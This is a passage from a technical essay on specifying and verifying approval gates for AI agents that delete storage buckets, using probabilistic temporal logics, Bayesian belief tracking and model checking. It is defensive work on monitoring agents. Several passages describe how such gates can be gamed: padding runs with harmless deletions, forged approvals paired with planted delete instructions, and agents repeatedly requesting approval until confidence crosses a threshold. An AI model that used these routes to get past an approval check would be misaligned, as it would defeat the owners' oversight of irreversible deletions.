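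If the inequalities have a solution, maximizing the share of one combination gives the highest probability that the requirements allow for it. For an unwanted combination, such as a deletion with no approval, this maximum is the worst case. The number of combinations doubles with every added formula, so the method suits short lists of requirements. Maggi and colleagues left its implementation to future work.

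They also point out that existing software can extract such requirements from records. Process-mining tools search an event log for temporal rules and report each rule's support, the proportion of recorded runs that satisfy it. A support of 0.98 can be read as a probability of 0.98. But every run with no deletion counts as support for a rule about deletions, and run requirements in general have the same weakness.

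### What the 99% applies to

The most direct translation of the owner's sentence is P≥0.99[G(delete → authorized)]. This requirement can hold even if every deletion the agent makes is unauthorized. Suppose the agent deletes something in 1% of its runs, always without authorization. The other 99% of runs contain no deletion, so they obey the rule and the requirement holds.

One remedy is to count only runs in which the agent deletes something, and to require a conditional probability of at least 0.99 that all deletions in such a run are authorized. For the agent just described, this probability is zero. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) presents cpCTL, which extends PCTL with conditional probabilities P[φ | ψ]. On a Markov chain, a tool can compute P[φ ∧ ψ] and P[ψ] separately and divide the first by the second.

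The ratio is undefined for an agent that never deletes anything, so the requirement needs an extra clause that lets such an agent pass. The ratio is also harder to bound in a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices whose probabilities are not fixed. A choice that makes a violation more likely may also make deletions more likely, so one cannot find the worst ratio by treating its numerator and denominator separately.

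With at most one deletion per run, the conditional requirement is at least as strict as the original. If a run contains a deletion with probability d, and a fraction u of those deletions is unauthorized, the probability of a bad run is d × u. The original requirement limits d × u to 1%, so an agent can meet it by deleting rarely, while the conditional requirement limits u itself.

Another difficulty is that a run is less likely to be clean the more deletions it contains. If a run contains 100 deletions and each is independently authorized with probability 0.99, the whole run is clean with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 99% of such runs to be clean, each deletion would have to be authorized with probability about 0.9999. At the error rates from the previous section, if 1% of proposed deletions are bad and users' clicks leave 0.89% bad among those approved, a run with 100 approved deletions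 is clean about 41% of the time. With the classifier's 0.17%, the figure is about 84%. Both figures assume independent errors.

The probability that a run is clean depends heavily on whether unauthorized deletions occur independently. An agent that misreads one standing permission may make 100 unauthorized deletions in a row in one run and none in others. If this happens in 1% of runs, each deletion is still authorized with probability 0.99, but 99% of runs are clean. If every run instead contained exactly one unauthorized deletion, the probability for each deletion would be the same, but no run would be clean. The average number of unauthorized deletions per run is one in both cases, as it is when they occur independently.

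The owner might therefore want to bound the share of all deletions that are authorized, which is the expected number of authorized deletions divided by the expected number of deletions. Because this is a ratio of counts rather than a probability of runs, the logics described above cannot express it. The table compares the three readings.

| What the agent does | Clean runs, among all runs | Clean runs, among runs with a deletion | Authorized share of deletions |
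|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes once in 1% of runs, never with authorization | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Deletes once in every run, with authorization 99% of the time | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Deletes 100 times in every run, each authorized independently with probability 0.99 | 37% | 37% | 99% |
| Deletes 100 times in every run, all unauthorized in 1% of runs and all authorized in the rest | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Deletes once with authorization in 99% of runs, and 99 times without it in 1% | 99% | 99% | 50% |

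An operator can improve each of these figures without making the agent safer. Splitting a task with 100 deletions into 100 tasks with one deletion each raises the share of clean runs from 37% to 99%, though the agent makes the same deletions with the same errors. A requirement on runs therefore means little unless it also defines where a run starts and ends. Similarly, an agent that deletes one payroll bucket without permission can raise its share of authorized deletions to 99% by also deleting 99 empty buckets that it has permission to delete.

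An average over deletions can also hide a bad category. Suppose that 99% of deletions are of staging buckets and are authorized 99.9% of the time, while the remaining 1% are of payroll buckets and are authorized half the time. The overall share is 99.4%. A nested PCTL formula can require the bound to hold separately in each situation:

P≥1[G(propose → P≥0.99[X(delete → authorized)])],

where *propose* means that the agent is about to issue a deletion. The payroll case now fails the requirement. But this works only if the model has separate states for staging and payroll proposals. If it merges them into one state, the formula sees only the average.

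The inner probability in this formula concerns what happens next in the model, not the gate's uncertainty about whether permission already exists. In a state where *authorized* has a truth value, P assigns it probability 1 or 0, even if nobody can tell which.

### Agents that keep running

A run requirement with an unlimited "always" is usable if the agent's task ends, because the agent then has finitely many chances to break the rule. An agent that looks after the storage system permanently has no such limit. If every step has the same probability ε > 0 of an unauthorized deletion, regardless of earlier steps, the probability of n clean steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. So P≥p[G(delete → authorized)] fails for every p above zero, whether the agent errs once in a hundred steps or once in a billion.

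A time bound restores the difference. PCTL's step-limited operators allow

P≥0.99[G≤k (delete → authorized)],

which requires the rule to hold for the next k steps with probability at least 0.99. If ε is one in 100,000, the requirement holds for k up to 1,005. After 100,000 steps, the probability of a clean record is about 37%.

The number of steps is therefore as much a part of the requirement as the percentage. For small risks, if k is ten times larger and the percentage stays the same, the risk per step must be about ten times lower. Steps are also an awkward unit for an owner, because an agent might take 20 in a busy minute and none overnight. A bound in days or deletions may be closer to what the owner cares about, provided the model counts them.

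A bounded requirement also doesn't restrict what happens after step k, so an agent could meet it and then make any number of unauthorized deletions. The natural fix is to treat each day, for example, as a new run with its own requirement. The daily probability must then be chosen carefully, because an agent that exactly meets a 99% requirement each day, with days independent, has a probability of only 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, of going a year without an unauthorized deletion.

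### Use with language-model agents

Researchers have rarely applied run requirements to agents built on language models. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 are based on temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, on a probabilistic model. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs and uses it to warn of likely violations. Its tests covered household tasks and autonomous driving. The review also mentions AgentGuard, which is not among the 38 studies. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and checks probabilistic properties against it. Dantas and colleagues suggest that future research check PCTL formulas on chains learned from agents' behavior.

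The count of one in 38 is probably somewhat low. None of the review's eight main search strings includes terms for probability or Markov models. When the reviewers repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies, including AgentGuard, that the original search had missed even though they were already available. Still, the search strings did cover temporal logic and runtime verification, where one would expect work on run requirements to appear.

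Gates such as Agent-C can enforce a deterministic approval rule on a model that samples at random. Dantas and colleagues argue that deterministic specifications don't suit language models because the models are inherently random, but this goes too far for approval rules. Requiring that a run obeys the rule with a given probability becomes useful when there is no gate, when calls can bypass the gate, or when the rule refers to authorization itself, which may remain uncertain even with the log.

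The review's own definitions also show how unfamiliar the field still is with probabilistic requirements. They allow PCTL formulas as safety properties of a plan, but define satisfaction on the single finite run that the plan produces. A rule either holds or doesn't in one run, so a bound of 0.99 makes no difference unless the formula is evaluated over a distribution of runs.

Owners who don't know temporal logic could write their requirements in English and have a language model translate them. According to Dantas and colleagues, more than 90% of the LTL formulas that leading models produce are syntactically correct. The share that also have the intended meaning ranges from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the tool handles ambiguous wording. For PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, the review's abstract gives lower figures of 24.8% for GPT-4o without examples and 34.2% for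 the best fine-tuned model.

These figures are a weak guide to current models because the LTL range comes from a 2023 paper on a translation tool and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The reviewers' later check also judged three of the studies on translation into temporal logic to be out of scope because they did not involve agents. However, none of the 38 studies reports a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks, and neither LTL nor the PDDL problems in these tests contain probability bounds.

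Adding a probability bound requires choosing what the probability is measured over, and a well-formed formula can still make the wrong choice. For example, P≥0.99[G(delete → authorized)] is a well-formed translation of "deletes are authorized with 99% probability", but an agent that only makes unauthorized deletions can satisfy it by deleting in just one run out of a hundred.

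## Requiring confidence at the moment of action

A run requirement gives a gate little help with the deletion in front of it, because it limits how many runs may break the rule without settling which ones. To decide about one deletion, the gate can use its belief, or probability, that the deletion is authorized. A belief requirement sets a minimum for this probability whenever the agent takes the action. For the storage agent it could be

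G(delete → belief(authorized) ≥ 0.95),

where belief(authorized) stands for that probability.

The formula contains a probability but no P operator. The gate's belief is a definite number at each step, so "belief(authorized) ≥ 0.95" is either true or false at that step, as *approve* and *revoke* are. The rest is ordinary LTL, and the whole formula is a safety property. The gate can enforce it much as it enforces the withdrawal rule, by computing its belief and, if the result is below 0.95, denying the deletion or asking a person. A single log is enough to detect a violation if it records the gate's beliefs, which isn't the case for a requirement that only some percentage of runs below 100% must meet.

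Whether a deletion meets a belief requirement depends on the evidence the gate had at the time. A deletion at belief 0.97 complies even if the owner never gave permission, and a deletion at belief 0.60 is a violation even if she did. The run requirement P≥0.95[G(delete → authorized)] depends only on the probability that a run contains no unauthorized deletions, regardless of what anyone could have known at the time.

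The position of "always" (G) also matters. G(delete → belief(authorized) ≥ 0.95) applies the threshold to each deletion separately, while belief(G(delete → authorized)) ≥ 0.95 applies it to all deletions together, which is much stricter. If the agent makes 20 deletions, each at belief 0.95 and with independent errors, the belief that all 20 are authorized is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019) uses the first form for robots, translating "x should be positive with at least 95% probability" into a formula that tests the probability at every step.

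The logic's "not" is unusual because negating a predicate means being confident of the opposite. If the belief that a deletion is authorized is 0.60 and the threshold is 95%, neither "authorized" nor "not authorized" holds, so a gate that blocked deletions only when "not authorized" held would allow the deletion. The approval rule should require confidence that permission exists, as the formula above does.

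### Updating the belief

Authorization is a hidden state, because the gate observes only evidence of it. The standard way to track a hidden state is a recursive Bayes filter, which Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Distribution Temporal Logic*, write as follows:

new belief in s = h(s, a, o) × Σ P(s′, a, s) × old belief in s′, divided by the total of this expression over all states s.

The sum runs over the possible previous states s′. P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a takes the system from s′ to s, and h(s, a, o) is the probability of observation o if the system is in s. The filter therefore accounts first for changes since the last step and then for the new evidence. It needs only the old belief, so the gate does not have to reread the log.

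With just two states, authorized and not authorized, the filter is short. Suppose authorization lapses with probability λ per step and never returns by itself. Let r be the number of times likelier the observation is if the deletion is authorized than if it is not. Then

predicted = (1 − λ) × old belief

new belief = r × predicted / (r × predicted + 1 − predicted).

An observation with r = 1 carries no information and leaves the prediction as it is.

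For example, suppose the gate's belief that a deletion is authorized is 0.90 after the owner's message, and authorization lapses with probability 2% per step. After ten steps without further evidence, the belief falls to 0.90 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.735. If a new signal then arrives that is eight times as likely if the deletion is authorized as if it is not, the belief rises to 8 × 0.735 / (8 × 0.735 + 0.265), or about 0.957.

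| Moment | Belief | Decision at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| After the owner's message | 0.90 | deny or ask |
| Ten steps later | 0.735 | deny or ask |
| On the fresh signal | 0.957 | allow |
| One step after that | 0.938 | deny or ask |

The withdrawal rule would have allowed the deletion at all of these moments, because nobody had revoked the approval. With these figures, the belief requirement allows it only in the same step as the fresh signal, which would be difficult in practice. To allow more time, an operator would need stronger signals, a lower threshold, or evidence that authorization lapses less often than 2% per step.

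A weak signal changes the belief very little. The user clicks in Anthropic's experiment correspond to an r of about 1.12, and one such click would raise the belief only from 0.735 to 0.757.

The calculation above assumes that an owner who changes her mind never announces it. If she announces half of these changes, her silence is evidence that she still approves. Ten steps without an announcement then leave the belief at about 0.80 instead of 0.735, because in some of the runs where she withdrew permission, she would have announced it by now.

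Since the transition probabilities depend on the action, the filter can also represent an approval that covers only one deletion. Once the agent deletes a bucket, the model moves most of the probability to "not authorized", so the belief that a second deletion is authorized starts low. This handles the run from the first section in which the owner approves one deletion and the agent makes two.

### Formulas that mix beliefs and facts

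Jones and colleagues introduced Distribution Temporal Logic to state requirements on systems of this kind. They model the system as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state is hidden but produces observations that depend on it. The logic's formulas are built from state predicates, such as *authorized*, which concern the hidden state, and belief predicates, which can be any numerical condition on the whole probability distribution that the filter maintains.

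That freedom allows more than thresholds, as an example from Jones and colleagues' introduction shows. Someone flips one of three coins with different frequencies of heads and has to identify it. The rule is to keep flipping until the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out the probability is, falls below a limit, then choose the most likely coin. They say that POCTL\*, the existing logic for partially observable Markov chains, cannot express either half of this rule. It can compare a probability with a constant, but entropy is not a linear function of the belief, and choosing the most likely coin means comparing probabilities with each other.

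For approvals, the useful feature is that one formula can refer to both the gate's belief and the truth:

F(delete ∧ belief(authorized) ≥ 0.95 ∧ ¬authorized).

This describes a run in which the gate at some point allowed an unauthorized deletion with high confidence. Jones and colleagues' version of the logic has "eventually" and "until" but no "always", so it cannot express the belief requirement itself. A monitor only needs the violation, which the logic can express as F(delete ∧ belief(authorized) < 0.95).

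Given the record of a finished run, their procedure calculates the probability that the hidden states satisfied the formula. It first checks whether the recorded beliefs allow the formula to hold. If so, it lists every sequence of hidden states that fits the record and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the formula. These probabilities take later observations into account. Suppose the agent deletes the bucket when the gate's belief that this is authorized is 0.957, and the next morning the owner writes to ask where her files are. Such a message is 20 times more likely if the deletion was unauthorized. Given the message, the probability that the deletion was authorized falls to about 53%, and the formula for a confident mistake holds with probability 47%. The deletion still met the belief requirement, because that requirement depends on the gate's belief at the time.

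The only test was a simulation of a rescue robot that searches two rooms with unreliable sensors and moves survivors to safety. Jones and colleagues ran 250 trials of 16 steps for each of two strategies. When the robot changed rooms on a fixed schedule, the calculated probability of satisfying the formula averaged 0.855, and all survivors were safe in 86% of trials. When it waited until its belief about a room was sufficiently certain, the calculated probability averaged 0.992, and all survivors were safe in 91.6% of trials. Waiting improved the outcome, but the calculated probability was then 7.6 percentage points higher than the actual success rate.

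The method of Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues plans actions to improve the robot's belief, such as moving to a place with a better view, rather than having it wait passively. For the storage agent, the equivalent is to ask the owner. To keep the problem tractable, their planner assumes that each observation will be the most likely one. An agent that planned its requests this way would assume the owner's most likely answer, which is usually yes, so it would need to plan again after a refusal.

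A belief requirement can also go inside a run requirement. Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, define a variant of PCTL whose basic statements are about an agent's beliefs. One of their examples requires that, with probability at least 0.05, a coffee-fetching robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. The corresponding formula for a storage agent,

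P≥0.90[F(belief(authorized) ≥ 0.95)],

requires the gate to become confident enough to allow a deletion in at least 90% of runs. An operator would want to know this before installing the gate, since a strict threshold may leave the agent unable to do its job. Liu and Lakemeyer prove that no algorithm can verify every such program, even if the effects of each action never depend on the current state.

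### The amount of evidence behind a belief

A belief of 0.9 can be based on a handful of cases or on hundreds. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) proposes a temporal logic that represents this difference. Each basic statement has an "opinion" as its value, a notion taken from subjective logic. An opinion divides a total of 1 between belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, and also contains a base rate a, the probability one would assign with no evidence. "Belief" here means only the part of the total based on supporting evidence, so it is lower than the gate's belief in the sense used above. The gate's belief corresponds to the expected probability, b + a × u.

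Opinions can come from counts. With x supporting observations, y opposing ones and a prior weight W, which is usually 2,

b = x / (x + y + W), d = y / (x + y + W), u = W / (x + y + W).

Suppose the gate estimates how often messages worded like the owner's actually authorize a deletion. In one case, people have checked 8 such messages, and all 8 did. In another, they have checked 88, and 80 did. The base rate is 0.5.

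| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 supporting, 0 opposing | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90 |
| 80 supporting, 8 opposing | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.90 |

A gate that used only the expected probability would treat the two opinions alike. This is correct for a single deletion, since the chance of authorization is 0.9 either way, but the difference matters when the gate applies the same estimate many times. An opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the unknown true rate of authorization, and the chance that this rate is below 80% is about 13% with the smaller sample and 0.4% with the larger one.

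Uncertainty is also the weight given to the base rate. If the base rate were 0.99 instead of 0.5, because agents rarely propose unauthorized deletions, the expected probability would rise to 0.998 with the small sample but only to 0.91 with the large one. With the small sample, a gate could therefore pass a 0.95 threshold because of an assumed base rate. Herd and colleagues suggest several decision rules, including one that guards against this by requiring both high belief and low uncertainty. If uncertainty were limited to 0.05, the gate would need at least 38 observations before it could allow any action.

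The temporal operators suit approvals less well. In Subjective LTL, "always" and "eventually" merge the opinions from successive steps into one opinion about a lasting hypothesis, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". The result can depend on which merging rule the user chooses. Herd and colleagues built a synthetic record in which the opinion that a situation is safe starts high, drops suddenly and recovers. Under two merging rules, the surrounding evidence outweighed the drop and "always safe" held, but under another it was refuted.

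A single unauthorized deletion breaks the rule, however many others were authorized, so evidence from other times should not outweigh a brief drop in confidence. Letting it do so may be sensible for a camera that misclassifies one image. Merging evidence over time also treats authorization as a lasting fact, while the Bayes filter allows it to lapse. A gate could instead use separate opinions for each deletion and check them against the threshold each time. Herd and colleagues evaluated the logic only on synthetic records and left tests on real systems to future work.

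### Why a belief is not a degree of truth

Fuzzy logic, like probability, assigns statements numbers between 0 and 1, but its numbers measure how true a vague statement is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the example "this person is old." A bucket can also be "old" to degree 0.7 even when everyone knows its exact age. "The owner permits this deletion" is either true or false, so a belief of 0.7 is the probability that it is true, given the gate's information.

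Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. In mainstream fuzzy logic, the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, point out that the probability of two events together, or the degree of belief in both, also depends on how the events are related. Suppose the gate's belief is 0.9 for each of two deletions. Its belief that both are authorized is 0.9 if one message covers both, so that either both are authorized or neither is. It is 0.81 if the two authorizations are independent, and it can be as low as 0.8. A fuzzy logic that takes the minimum would give 0.9 in all three cases.

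Distribution Temporal Logic is consistent with this, because its filter tracks the joint probabilities of complete states. Subjective LTL is only partly consistent with it. Its basic opinions describe beliefs, but it computes "and" by multiplying two opinions, which is correct only if they are independent. For two deletions that rely on the same message, the product would be too low.

### The average belief equals the success rate

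In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) prove that, under certain premises, an agent's expected belief in a condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. For the storage agent, whose gate has a belief requirement, the average belief in authorization at the moment of deletion equals the probability that a deletion is authorized.

They illustrate it with two agents, Alice and Bob, who should "fire" at the same time but communicate over an unreliable channel. Each message is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If Alice has the order to go, she sends Bob two messages. Bob fires if he receives at least one. He replies "yes" if he will fire and "no" if he received nothing. Alice then fires regardless of what she hears. The specification requires that, when Alice fires, both fire with probability at least 0.95.

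Both of Alice's messages are lost with probability 0.01, so the two fire together 99% of the time and meet the specification. Alice's belief that Bob is firing depends on the reply:

| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob fires | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 | 0.891 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

The products add up to 0.99, the success rate. But in 0.9% of the runs in which she fires, Alice knows that Bob will not. A belief requirement with any threshold above zero would forbid her from firing in those runs. If she did not fire after receiving a "no", the probability that both fire, given that she does, would rise to about 99.9%.

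The proof splits the cases in which the agent acts according to the information it had. Write ℓ for one possible state of information. Then, by the law of total probability,

P(authorized | delete) = Σ P(ℓ | delete) × P(authorized | ℓ and delete).

If deleting and being authorized are independent once ℓ is fixed, the last factor equals P(authorized | ℓ), which is the belief in state ℓ. The right-hand side is then the average belief at the moment of deletion.

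The theorem rests on three main premises:

- The probabilities are known. Every choice in the system, including those of the environment, has a fixed probability, and the beliefs use these same probabilities.
- The belief is the probability of the condition given all the information that the actor has at that moment.
- Given that information, whether the actor acts is independent of whether the condition holds.

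The theorem also assumes that runs are finite, that the actor knows the time and that it performs the action at most once per run. Repeated deletions meet the last assumption if they are numbered and each one, such as "the third deletion", is treated as a separate action. Across all the numbered deletions, the mean belief equals the share that are authorized, which was the third reading of "99%" in the previous section. If a gate always meets a threshold of 0.95, at least 95% of the deletions it allows are therefore authorized, but fewer than 95% of runs may be free of unauthorized deletions.

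### Meeting the threshold without succeeding

Without independence, an agent's belief can meet the threshold every time it acts, even though the required condition is always false. Zamir and Moses describe an agent that chooses at random, with equal probability, between two actions. Suppose the condition for the first action is "the agent is not performing the first action". The agent's belief in this condition is 0.5 before the choice, so it meets a threshold of 0.5 whenever the agent performs the first action. But the condition is then always false, because the choice determines whether it holds.

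The condition in this example is contrived because it refers to the action. Zamir and Moses prove that the problem cannot arise if the actor's information completely determines whether it acts, or if the condition depends only on the past and present. Authorization usually depends only on the past and present, so an agent that chose its own actions from its own information would satisfy independence, even if it chose at random.

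With a separate gate, however, one component has the belief and another chooses the action. Suppose a message leaves the gate with a belief of 0.95 that a deletion is authorized. The agent proposes the deletion in 10% of the cases where it is authorized and 50% of those where it is not, perhaps because whoever forged the approval also planted an instruction to delete. Out of 1,000 such messages, the agent proposes 95 authorized deletions and 25 unauthorized ones. Only 79% of the proposed deletions are authorized, although the gate's belief was 0.95 each time.

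The gate can correct this by treating the proposal as evidence. The proposal is five times as likely when the deletion is unauthorized as when it is authorized, so Bayes' rule lowers the gate's belief in authorization from 0.95 to 0.79, and the gate denies the deletion. A gate that updates on the proposal and then applies a fixed threshold satisfies the independence premise, because its information determines its decision. But the update requires the rates at which the agent proposes deletions when they are authorized and when they are not, and estimates from ordinary use may not hold under attack.

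### Succeeding without meeting the threshold

The converse also fails, since a high success rate does not guarantee that the gate often meets the same threshold. For every success rate p below 1, Zamir and Moses construct a system in which the actor's belief reaches p in an arbitrarily small share of the runs where it acts.

Suppose an agent behind an approval gate always deletes, and 95% of its deletions are authorized. In 1% of runs, the owner sends a signed confirmation, which happens only when the deletion is authorized, so the gate's belief that it is authorized is 1. In the other 99%, the gate receives an ordinary "ok", and its belief is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495. The success rate is exactly 95%, but the gate violates the requirement G(delete → belief(authorized) ≥ 0.95) in 99% of runs. The belief must reach 0.95 in at least some runs, because it averages 0.95 across all of them.

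In this construction the gate falls just short of the threshold. A high success rate does ensure that the belief is rarely far below the threshold. Zamir and Moses prove that if the success rate is at least 1 − δε, then the belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the runs in which the agent acts. For example, when δ and ε are both 0.1, if 99% of deletions are authorized, the belief is at least 90% in at least 90% of the runs in which the agent deletes.

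This follows from the gate's average doubt, where doubt is 1 minus belief. With a 99% success rate, the average doubt is 1%. If the doubt exceeded 10% in more than a tenth of the acting runs, those runs alone would push the average above 1%. The same success rate also guarantees a belief of at least 95% in at least 80% of the acting runs, and at least 98% in at least half of them. Guaranteeing a belief of 95% in 95% of the acting runs would require a success rate of 99.75%.

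Consider a gate that allows deletions at belief 0.995 nine times in ten and at belief 0.90 otherwise. If the premises hold, the authorized share is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.9855,

or 98.55%. This gate comfortably meets a requirement that 95% of deletions be authorized, yet it violates a belief requirement of 0.95 in every tenth deletion.

Enforcing the belief requirement would raise the authorized share to 99.5%. Of 1,000 deletions, 14.5 are unauthorized on average, and 10 of those are among the 100 that the gate allows at belief 0.90. Refusing these 100 would prevent about two thirds of the unauthorized deletions but would also block 90 authorized ones. A requirement on the overall share lets the operator offset doubtful deletions with safe ones, which is a good reason to prefer the belief requirement for buckets that nobody can restore.

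### Where a real gate departs from the premises

A deployed gate is most likely to violate the assumption that the probabilities are known. Nobody can look up how often owners silently change their minds, and the error rates of approvals vary with the task and the approver. Liu and Lakemeyer's framework allows an agent's model to differ from the real world, and their coffee robot shows the danger. The robot treats its sensor as perfect, but the sensor still reports coffee 10% of the time when the robot is one unit away from it. After one move and one positive reading, the robot is certain that it has arrived. With the same starting belief and the sensor's true error rates, its belief that it has arrived would be 0.8. A gate that treats every approval click as a real decision would be overconfident in the same way.

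A related error is to count repeated clicks from one inattentive owner as independent evidence. With a ratio of 1.12, 17 clicks in quick succession would raise the gate's belief from 0.735 to above 0.95. An agent that keeps asking until the gate allows the deletion would exploit this error even if it did not intend to deceive.

The same premise fails more thoroughly when there is an attacker, because there is no fixed probability that someone will forge an approval today. Zamir and Moses fix such choices in advance, so the theorem holds separately for each strategy the attacker might use. But the actual strategy is unknown to the gate, and a belief that is correct under one strategy may be badly wrong under another.

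The premise about information fails when the gate does not use information it has, or when the agent's proposals depend on information the gate lacks. A gate can have less information than the agent and still be *calibrated*, meaning that its beliefs match the facts on average. In *ToolFence* (2026), a language model judges whether the user's request authorizes each tool call. Any task context it receives includes at most twelve recent tool calls that returned without an error. If the agent read about a change of ownership twenty calls ago, that information can influence its proposals without reaching the judge. The judge also returns a decision to allow or deny rather than a probability, so a belief requirement would need an additional probability estimate.

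If the gate is a language model, its stated probabilities also may not be beliefs in the theorem's sense. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how closely models follow Bayes' rule. In one task, the models had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models departed substantially from the correct answer after a few experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came close to it. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro (a 2025 model) made up the results of simulations it could not run, but came close to the right answer once it could execute code. The tests did not include the strongest current models, which may well do better.

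These results suggest that the arithmetic should be the smaller problem. A gate can run the two-state filter in ordinary code and use the language model only to interpret messages. The models in the protein experiments also received the correct probabilities, whereas a gate's operator has to estimate them.

Keeping a model's probabilities consistent between calls is harder. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic laws of probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the test cases contained a violation for almost every combination of model and law. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the laws in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one of 30. A gate that starts a new conversation for every proposed action is therefore more prone to these violations.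 But one long conversation has a drawback too. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' belief updates matched the correct Bayesian updates less closely as a game went on. Storing the belief outside the model and passing it in at each step would avoid both problems.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether models' stated beliefs fit their decisions, notes that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that do not form a consistent probability distribution. The theorem would not apply to such beliefs, even if the model always acted on them.

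If the theorem's premises hold, the gate's average belief over the deletions it allows should match the fraction that are authorized, so an operator can test the premises together by comparing the two. Suppose the average belief is 98.55%, but owners confirm that only 930 of 1,000 randomly chosen deletions were authorized. That gap is far too large to be chance, so at least one premise is false. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the gate's belief is 0.99 for payroll buckets, where 90% of deletions are authorized, and 0.90 for staging buckets, where 99% are. With equal numbers of each, both averages are 94.5%, yet a threshold of 0.95 would allow every payroll deletion and block every staging deletion.

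## Calculating the probability from a model of the agent

Comparing a gate's beliefs with the facts requires a record of past deletions. But an operator who has a model of the agent's behavior can calculate, before the agent deletes anything, the probability that a run will obey an approval rule. The standard method is probabilistic model checking. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains, simulation estimates this probability from a sample of runs, whereas a model checker computes it from the whole model, up to a small numerical error. The result is still only as accurate as the model, and the transition probabilities below are invented.

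### Combining the rule with the agent's Markov chain

The model checker first turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. For the first-approval rule, (¬delete) W approve, three states are enough:

- *waiting*: there has been no approval signal and no deletion.
- *satisfied*: an approval signal has arrived, with no deletion at any earlier step.
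- *violated*: a deletion came first.

The automaton starts in *waiting* and, once it reaches *satisfied* or *violated*, stays there. The automaton for the withdrawal rule also needs three states, two for the values of the bit *standing*, which the gate already computes, and one for violations.

Next, the model checker combines the automaton with the agent's Markov chain. Suppose the chain has the states *working*, *asking*, *approved*, *deleting* and *finished*. The agent passes through *deleting* both in runs that obey the rule and in runs that break it, so the chain alone does not separate the two. In the combined model, called the product, each state is a pair such as (deleting, violated). The probabilities come from the agent's chain:

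P((s, q) → (s′, q′)) = P(s → s′) if reading s′ moves the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

There are 5 × 3 = 15 pairs, but a run can reach only eight of them. For example, no run reaches (approved, waiting), because an approval signal always moves the automaton out of *waiting*.

The model checker marks the pairs that contain *violated*. For each pair, it computes x, the probability of reaching a marked pair from there. Marked pairs have x = 1, and pairs with no path to a marked pair have x = 0. For every other pair, x is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities, which gives a system of linear equations. The zeros must be set before the system is solved because a finished run stays finished, so its equation would be x = x, which any number solves. Finally, the model checker compares 1 − x at the start of the run with the required probability.

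Rules about what must eventually happen need a different set of marked states. For endless runs, the model checker finds groups of pairs that a run can enter but never leave, determines which satisfy the rule, and calculates the probability of ending up in one of those.

### A chain solved by hand

From *working*, the storage agent deletes without asking with probability 0.02, asks the owner with probability 0.68, and finishes with probability 0.30. A request leads to an approval signal and a deletion with probability 0.9, after which the run ends. Otherwise the agent goes back to work. If x is the probability of an unapproved deletion from *working* and y is the same probability from *asking*, then

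x = 0.02 + 0.68y

y = 0.1x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.02 + 0.068x, so x = 0.02/0.932, or about 0.0215. The first-approval rule therefore holds with probability 0.979.

The authorization rule is harder to meet. Suppose that 2% of approvals do not amount to authorization, and that deletions without an approval signal are never authorized. A request now leads to an unauthorized deletion with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the equation becomes

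x = 0.02 + 0.68 × (0.018 + 0.1x) = 0.03224 + 0.068x.

The solution is about 0.0346, so the rule holds with probability 0.965. This version of the model has separate states for authorized and unauthorized deletions.

| Required probability | First-approval rule (0.979) | Authorization rule (0.965) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | passes | passes |
| 0.97 | passes | fails |
| 0.98 | fails | fails |
| 0.99 | fails | fails |

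The authorization rule passes at 0.95 only if the requirement covers all runs, including those in which the agent deletes nothing. The agent deletes something in 67.8% of runs and makes an unauthorized deletion in 3.46%, so the probability that a deletion is authorized is 1 − 0.0346/0.678, or 94.9%. The agent would narrowly fail a requirement that 95% of deletions be authorized.

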